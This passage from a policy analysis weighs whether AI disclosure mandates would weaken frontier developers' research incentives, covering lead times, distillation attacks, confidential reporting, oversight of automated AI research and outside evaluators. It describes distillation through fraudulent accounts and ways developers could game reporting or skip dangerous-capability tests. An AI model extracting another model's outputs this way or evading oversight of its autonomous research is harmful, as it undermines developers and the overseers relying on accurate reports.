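| Small European companies innovated less when they had to publish accounts | Applies in direction, but the loss could be larger | Applies mainly to unreleased models |
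| Listed American companies kept up their research when they had to give more detail | Doesn't apply | Applies to released models |
| Open code reduced effort and improved the best program | Applies, if the first discovery is affordable | Doesn't apply, because every group saw the scores |
| Stronger trade secret law raised research in some industries | Applies in reverse | Applies only to capabilities that rivals don't know about |

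The European shift from small companies to large ones doesn't apply to either kind of AI disclosure, because it may depend on how the rules cover companies of different sizes, and the AI laws cover them in the opposite way. The accounting studies also don't measure pursuit, and drug companies' reactions to one another's trials remain better evidence on it.

For methods, the evidence supports the critics' prediction that each developer would try less hard. But developers would also waste less work, so the evidence doesn't support the critics' further claim that progress would slow. Which effect is larger depends on the cost of the first discovery, and nobody has run the contest with projects that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

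Requiring capability reports on released models seems unlikely to reduce research much. Requiring public reports on unreleased models is riskier, especially if the developer is far ahead and has little to learn from others' reports.

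## How much AI developers' returns depend on secrecy

Forcing an AI developer to publish its methods weakens its incentive to do research only if it earns more when it is ahead of its rivals and its secrets help keep it ahead. A company that led because it owned the most computing power would lose little by explaining how it trains its models, while one that led because of a single technique could lose nearly all of its advantage.

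### How long a lead lasts

Leads over *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, are the easiest to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
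|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. The research organization Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at 4 months on its own index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at almost 10 months in December 2024 and has since narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months.

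These tests may understate how far the followers lag, though. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the lead on customers' real work could be about twice as long as the usual figures.

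The leading American companies are closer to one another. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The three companies had released those models within about two months of each other. Kimi scored 55, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. But by early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), about as far behind as the best open model had been before Kimi came out.

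All these figures leave out models that companies haven't released. The loss data that Kaplan published in December came with scores for three internal Anthropic models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists them. On Anthropic's index of overall ability, its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while internal models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3. So in December customers couldn't buy a model as good as the one Anthropic had in September, and a rival that matched Fable 5.2 would still have been months behind Anthropic's own researchers.

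DeepSeek-R1 shows that a rival can match a new capability without being told how. The 130 days in the table start in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published test results but hid the model's detailed reasoning and didn't explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek caught up in a little over four months and then published its own method. Secrecy about the method therefore protected OpenAI from DeepSeek for about four months, and publishing it would have given OpenAI a shorter lead.

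### How rivals already learn from one another

A lot of knowledge about training AI models is already public, so a disclosure mandate can't take away its secrecy. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs the training techniques behind two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The techniques include FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of a model's main calculations, and RMSNorm, which helps keep training stable. Researchers published FlashAttention in 2022 and RMSNorm in 2019. Developing either one took less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model in American state law. A rival could therefore have spared the compute to discover them itself, though it would also have needed compute for the ideas that failed.

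Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much this public knowledge reduces the computing needed to train a model. They took an open training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Improvements in data over the six years allowed a model to reach the same ability with a twelfth of the computing. Improvements in model design and training cut the computing by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together these public improvements cut the computing by a factor of about 44.

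The large contribution from data somewhat supports xAI's claim, in its lawsuit against California, that its choice of datasets is a valuable secret. But Patel and Han studied models that used only a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ operations, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can train on more low-quality text without harm.

Employees carry knowledge between companies, as they did from Harshaw to Bicron. California, where several leading laboratories have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's employees to get xAI's trade secrets. OpenAI denied this.

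A rival can also copy what a model does, without learning how its developer achieved it, by training another model on its answers. This is called *distillation*, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had accused seven laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

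Anthropic then made copying harder, partly by restricting access to Claude's reasoning. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates from early evidence that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points out that a laboratory can buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties, a gap that is harder to close.

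The tighter defenses were a rough test of how much the followers had relied on copying. Chinese developers released little of note for about two months after the defenses tightened, and DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* describes a growing suspicion that their progress had come from distillation. Then Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the leader. This doesn't prove that Moonshot could manage without distillation, because it may have collected its data before then. American security agencies have made similar accusations against six Chinese firms, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic have shown how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

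Because of these leaks, developers would lose less from forced publication than they would in an industry that kept its secrets well. But Anthropic wouldn't hide Claude's reasoning, which some customers presumably found useful, unless it expected to gain something from slowing its rivals down.

### Methods, computing power and customers

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more. His view contradicts the once reasonable assumption that the leading developers were ahead because they could afford the biggest training runs, which would make their methods of little use to developers with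 less money.

If Kaplan is right, critics of forced publication have a stronger case, because a rival with Anthropic's recipe wouldn't need an exceptional amount of computing to follow it. (It also means that most of these models may fall below the threshold in the American state laws. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵.)

But Kaplan also says that computing power is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to test ideas, to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A published recipe would give a rival the results of past experiments, but the rival would still need computing power to run new ones.

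Computing power may also determine how much a rival can get out of a method. The Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on how much more computing the LSTM would have needed to match the Transformer. With about 10¹⁵ operations, it would have needed 6 times as much, and with 10¹⁷, 28 times as much. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives an estimate of 91 times. If newer techniques behave the same way, publishing one would help Google far more than it would help a university. That would hurt the developer, because its closest competitors also have the most computing.

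Competitors can copy a company's methods more easily than they can win its customers. Even a company that gives away its finished model can still charge people to use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), so hardly anyone can run it on a home computer. Moonshot, its developer, sells access for $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model writes. But any cloud company with enough hardware can offer the same model, which limits what Moonshot can charge.

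Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which a competitor would not get from a published paper.

A lead over competitors still matters. Interconnects also observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that the cost of a task falls dramatically once an open model can do it. A developer with plenty of computing power and millions of users still has to keep finding valuable things that only its own models can do.

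### What losing part of a short lead does to effort

In the effort model, *e*\* = (*mT* + *R*)/*c*, so a shorter lead lowers a developer's effort by

(share of its return that comes from being ahead) × (share of the lead that it loses).

The two firms in the earlier examples got 12.5% and 62.5% of their return from a ten-month lead, so losing four months of that lead cut their effort by 5% and 25% respectively.

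AI developers' leads are closer to three months than to ten, so each month matters more. The table shows the chance of success each firm would aim for, starting from 50%.

| Share of the return that comes from being ahead | Loses one month of a ten-month lead | Loses one month of a three-month lead | Loses half its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 49.4% | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| 62.5% | 46.9% | 39.6% | 34.4% |

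The middle column shows the risk of reports on unreleased models. If such a report led rivals to catch up a month sooner, a developer in the bottom row would cut its effort by about a fifth. A report on a released model would have almost no effect on the developer. The last column applies to method disclosures and assumes that secret methods account for half of the lead, and computing, customers and data for the rest.

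Outsiders cannot easily tell which row an AI developer belongs in. In October 2026, Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro although it was only three points ahead. Customers may be willing to pay a lot for a slightly better model, which would put Anthropic near the bottom row. Or they may be paying for reliability, or to avoid the trouble of switching, and would keep paying after a rival caught up. The bottom row seems more likely, at least for the hardest work, because prices fall steeply once open models can do a task.

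The table also leaves out what a developer would learn from its rivals' disclosures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reached the same score in the autumn of 2026 while keeping their methods secret from one another, and they are unlikely to have found all the same tricks. If all three had to publish, each would get new ideas from the other two. A developer that lost half its lead, as in the bottom row, would try as hard as before if those ideas cut its research costs by 31%. A saving that large is plausible for companies that are level, but not for one far ahead of the others.

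### Companies that give their models away

DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to contradict the claim that developers need secrecy. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and described how it trained the model, and has kept releasing new models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then spent heavily on another round of reinforcement learning to make K3.1 Pro. It published the new weights only 12 days after it began selling access.

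One objection is that these companies are behind their rivals. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares only about its margin over its best rival. Opening a model speeds up the developer's progress, because outsiders fix bugs, suggest improvements and want to work for the developer. It also speeds up rivals' progress, because they can study the model and build on it. A developer therefore benefits from opening its model only if it gains more than its best rival does.

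In an example based on their equations, the leader has made 100 units of progress and the follower 80. Either would gain 5 units from outsiders by opening its model. The leader would gain only 2 units from the follower's model, while the follower would gain 10 from the leader's.

| | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Leader's margin | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither opens its model | 100 | 80 | 20 | 180 |
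| Only the follower opens | 102 | 85 | 17 | 187 |
| Only the leader opens | 105 | 90 | 15 | 195 |

The follower gains by opening its model and the leader doesn't, even though total progress would be greatest if the leader opened its model. Supporters of disclosure could use the bottom row to argue for a mandate. But Mladenovic and colleagues assume that each developer does a fixed amount of work on its own, and critics of disclosure expect a mandate to reduce that work.

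The pattern in the model fits the facts, since every open release Raschka lists trailed the best proprietary model by at least two months. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore show that a company can publish its models and keep investing when it has little lead to lose. They don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic would do the same, and Moonshot might well become more secretive if it took the lead.

### What the leading developers choose to publish

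The leading AI companies have become more secretive about their methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state commissioned, found "systemic opacity in key areas", such as how developers acquire their data. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which a Stanford-led team rates developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The drop partly reflects tougher questions and a different set of companies, but developers were especially secretive about their training data and computing.

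AI developers also guard evidence about how much AI speeds up their own research. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation organization METR unusual access to study this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

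A month later, Anthropic published its loss curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted METR report contained the same kind of figures. If he was right, Anthropic gave its rivals information in December that it had withheld in November. Between those disclosures, OpenAI had published its own figures and Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to follow. Perhaps Anthropic had overestimated the harm of publishing, or perhaps it accepted the harm to encourage OpenAI to keep sharing.

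Anthropic told its competitors that it had three unreleased models, and how good they were, though no law required it to. Verrecchia's theory of voluntary disclosure suggests that it expected the news to do it little harm. But Anthropic was already ahead and the news was impressive, so the announcement may have pleased investors or discouraged weaker rivals. A developer that had just found a way to overtake Anthropic might have much more to lose from a similar announcement.

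Anthropic has also been willing to give up lead time. 机器之心 reports that its chief executive announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and probably more than a developer would lose by reporting its capabilities. Anthropic can bear the delay more easily than most because it has stronger models in reserve, and it hopes that its rivals will slow down too. If a law required every developer to report its progress, each would at least know that its rivals had to do the same.

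## Whether reports can inform overseers without informing rivals

Developers would lose very little lead time under a reporting law if officials could read the reports and rivals couldn't. Legislators can try to achieve this in several ways, but each reveals some information to rivals and withholds some from the public.

| Design | What rivals still learn | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Nothing, unless it leaks or officials visibly act on it | Any way to check the developer, or the officials |
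| Delayed publication | Where the developer stood some months ago | The chance to object in time |
| Combined figures for the industry | How far they are from the average of the others | Which developer is responsible for a problem |
| Conclusions without methods | That an advance is possible and worth pursuing | The evidence for the conclusions |

Keeping reports confidential does the most to protect the incentive to do research. In the effort model, a developer that earns most of its return while ahead aims for a 50% chance of success. If a public report takes one month off its three-month lead, it aims for 39.6%. If the report is instead confidential, with a 10% chance of leaking, the expected loss is a tenth of a month and the developer aims for 49%. Ding's model of safety warnings also supports a confidential channel. With confidential reports, however, the public has to trust officials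 to understand the filings, which an office as small as New York's might struggle to do.

Delaying publication hides a sudden leap better than a steady trend. Anthropic's internal models scored 181.8 on its ability index in September 2026 and 186.3 in November. If Anthropic had published each score three months late, a rival reading the November score in February could have extended the trend and guessed that Anthropic had by then reached about 193. Delay is most useful when somebody needs time to act before the information is public. For example, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to let it fix the problems they find before they publish. But people who learn in September that a laboratory automated its experiments in March can no longer influence what it did in between.

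### Quarterly filings on automated research

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines three of these designs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the blueprint in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, noting that a federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

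The blueprint would cover any developer that has trained or started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The state laws use revenue instead of spending, so they can miss a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. The blueprint would not cover a developer that never trained such a large model, and Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without training one. ARI wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities.

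Every quarter, each of these developers would tell the government how far it has automated its AI research. ARI modeled the filings on the reports that listed American companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An examiner could check the main figures, such as the share of computing power spent on work that AI systems do autonomously. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI systems replace, but only as a supplement.

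The filing would also describe human oversight, including what share of the AI systems' output people examine and whether they can step in before that output feeds into further research. The developer would also have to consider whether so much output arrives so quickly that supervisors can't check it properly.

Under ARI's plan, if automation changes materially between quarterly filings, the developer must notify the federal government within four business days of discovering the change. The laboratory in the earlier example, whose model learned in March to run experiments without human help, might have sent California a confidential risk summary some months later. With ARI's rule, the federal government would know about a week after the laboratory did. The four-day notice would also be the most damaging document to leak, because it would be recent and would tell rivals something they hadn't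 expected.

The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Developers would publish summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would publish an annual report combining all developers' figures.

Combining the figures gives limited protection because ARI expects to cover only a handful of developers. Suppose four of them file, and the yearly report lists the average share of research computing they spend on autonomous work as 40%. A developer whose own figure is 25% can work out that the other three average 45%. If only two had filed, it could work out its rival's exact figure. This is why statistical agencies often withhold totals for such small groups. The harm would still be modest, since many of the figures would be several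 months old and leads in AI last only a few months.

The average would also hide differences between developers from the public. An average of 40% could mean that all four were at 40%, or that three were at 20% and the fourth had automated everything. The second case is much more alarming, but only the government would know which was true.

Officials can also reveal a secret by acting on it. ARI would let senior officials order a developer to stop using or developing a dangerous model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Rivals would probably hear about the court case and guess that the model was unusually capable. ARI expects such orders to be rare.

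Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI systems will produce runaway acceleration or stall, and much of the evidence is held by companies with reason to keep it private. Apart from any use in enforcement, quarterly figures filed by several developers would let the government see which was happening, even if the public had to wait for the yearly average.

### Details about internal models

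ARI's special filings mainly measure how much research AI systems do and how well people supervise it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also report on the models that do the work. It includes any model given privileged tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. A report would cover the model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, as well as the company's rules for employees.

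Charnock and colleagues consider what each kind of detail might tell a competitor, and suggest different treatment for different details.

| Information | What a rival could learn | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one | That a new training run has started, well before release | Tell regulators and auditors first, and the public after a short delay |
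| Share of computing used by internal models | That the developer is moving resources into automated research | Publish a high-level summary, or give the figures only in confidence |
| Tasks the model performs | Where AI fits into the developer's training process | Publish a general description and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Scores on tests of research and programming | How capable the model is | Report after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first |

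Charnock and colleagues recognize that competitors might speed up their own automated research if they learned that a developer had moved computing power into such work. They don't raise the same concern about test scores, which they treat mainly as a burden on the developer. But disclosing a high score for an unreleased model could easily have the same effect. They point out that Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic chose when to do so. A law requiring scores every 90 days would be safer if developers sent scores for unreleased models only to regulators.

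Their general descriptions have the opposite problem. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". This is no use to a rival, but the public can't tell from it whether the model was doing minor tasks or designing its successor. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to report the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That figure would be much more informative about safety and would reveal little about how the training works.

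*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier proposal that deals with dangerous capabilities. It borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker and allows time for a fix before telling the public. If a developer or independent researcher found that a model could, for example, break into computer systems, they would report this to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to *defenders*, people who can do something about the danger. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers the capability before release, and the government then works with AI companies to use that capability to protect critical infrastructure.

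This process delays the news for the public but not necessarily for rivals, because O'Brien and colleagues count other AI companies among the defenders. A coordinator could reduce the problem by sending each defender only what it needs. A browser maker needs to know about the flaws in its browser, but not which model found them or how that model scored on tests. Another AI laboratory asked to guard against the same capability in its own models would need to know more, and would almost certainly learn that someone else had already developed that capability.

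Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies might then overwhelm officials with trivial reports to avoid liability for leaving something out, or report too little for fear that a report outside the definition would have no legal protection. ARI's term "material change" carries the same risk until the regulator defines it. A fixed threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of autonomous work, would be clearer but easier to get around.

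### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could read its secrets and tell the public what those secrets imply. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

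The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival, as Harshaw's former employees did. The precautions under discussion included having laboratory staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Both would make the evaluations worse, because employees may be less candid in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who knows several laboratories is more likely to notice when one is unusually careless. A waiting period between jobs would still allow some of that experience, but a secret training technique could still be valuable when the period ended.

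According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

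In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for one of them, a nonprofit research laboratory:

- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can say publicly whether these restrictions affected its conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused.
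- Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The third term protects OpenAI where publication could shorten its lead the most. It also keeps the public from learning about the models that outsiders can't test. The committee can read the findings about these models, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the terms don't provide for sending the report to a government body.

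Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer assessment in which six people work at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its rules on redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

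Critics think OpenAI has broken a promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

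Informing overseers without informing rivals is harder when the same fact is both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Another person told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In its study of Anthropic, for example, METR concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the key evidence behind them.

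Rivals learned that automated research was working at Anthropic, which gave them a good reason to automate their own. The public learned the same thing but couldn't check the hidden evidence, much of which METR warned had several plausible interpretations. Redactions protect methods well, but a rival deciding whether to speed up reacts mainly to the conclusion. Hiding the conclusion too would have protected Anthropic better, but the public would have lost a warning that led some people to call for new regulation.

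### Vague wording and unnecessary redactions

A developer can comply with a reporting rule and reveal very little. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the confidential version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

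The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have thought the company was at 1.3. Some companies obscured their patents in much the same way after the AIPA. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also says those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

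A law could require a number and a range instead of a phrase, but rivals would also learn more from a precise public number. A better check is to put the number in the confidential report and have an outsider confirm that the public summary represents it fairly. METR was able to do this for Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it the confidential version. The outsider needs enough expertise to interpret the evidence and is another possible source of leaks.

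An outside reader is also a good check on unnecessary redactions if it can tell the public when a redaction matters. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This puts little burden on the developer, but METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. An official with the power to overrule redactions would be a stronger check, but developers would probably challenge some decisions in court, and publishing a secret by mistake can't be undone.

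Audits and penalties are more useful against false figures than against selective wording. ARI would penalize developers that knowingly make false statements or fail to keep the required records, and protect those that correct honest mistakes. Examiners could compare a filing with the computing logs behind it. But even an accurate figure can mislead. If the law counted work as autonomous only when nobody intervened for an hour, a developer could pay someone to press a button every 50 minutes. ARI's questions about whether people really examine the work would help expose this, but examiners would also have to watch the process, not just read the logs.

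### The timing of reports

Firms already consider rivals when deciding what to announce, as Angenendt and Ganglmair found with pending patents. An AI developer with some control over timing could report early when its lead looked likely to discourage rivals, and delay reporting when they might catch up.

ARI leaves developers some room to delay or avoid reporting. Its four-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers a change, so a developer that measures its automation only at the end of each quarter won't discover a change until then. A developer could also let the share of autonomous work rise from 20% to 60% in eight steps of five points and argue that no single step was material.

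The regulator could counter the second tactic by measuring the change since the last filing instead of since the last step. To counter the first, it could require measurement on a fixed schedule. Charnock and colleagues' rule of every major update or 90 days would catch a new model promptly, but could miss a sudden change in how a developer uses an existing one. Monthly measurement would catch more of these changes. Checking computing logs every month would take little work if the developer already kept them, but repeating difficult tests of a model's research ability takes a lot of computing power and careful staff work.

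### Running fewer tests

A developer can't report a danger it hasn't looked for. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If nobody notices the danger, it would cost the developer an average of $50 million in accidents and lawsuits. A $2 million test would reveal the danger, and the developer could then fix it for $10 million. But if the developer had to publish the result, it would lose another $35 million in lead time and reputation.

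| What the developer must do with a dangerous result | Expected gain from testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 million |
| Publish it | −$1 million |
| Report it in confidence, with a 10% chance of a leak | $5.3 million |

The developer would test voluntarily in the first and third cases, but a duty to publish would make it prefer not to know. Confidential reports therefore have another advantage besides protecting lead time. ARI also promises that the government won't penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. That helps, but a truthful filing could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting duties, so the promise might not reassure a nervous developer much.

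If a legislature wants dangerous results made public anyway, it has to require testing. Skipping the test saves this developer $1 million, so if inspectors catch one skipped test in five, the fine has to exceed $5 million to deter it. That is more than the maximum fine for a violation in any of the three states.

Even a large fine wouldn't guarantee a good test. Suppose a weaker test costs $1 million and finds only half the dangers. Compared with not testing, the weaker test would leave the developer $0.5 million worse off and the better test $1 million worse off, so a developer required to test would choose the weaker one. The law would therefore have to set standards for the tests, and somebody would have to update the standards as models changed.

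Government examiners could also run tests themselves. ARI wants them to do this from the start, and to inspect each developer's safety practices as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that the developer has not responded, and inspections can reveal that the developer never ran a test it had promised. Both need specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and ARI asks for dedicated funding and hiring powers.

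ARI doubts that the government could keep examining every developer continuously as the industry grows, so it would later let accredited private firms do some of the work. To stay independent, these firms would be paid by developers through a fund run by the regulator, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The private firms and the government's examination teams would rotate so that they didn't grow too close to the companies they examined. But each rotation would increase the number of people who had seen a developer's secrets.
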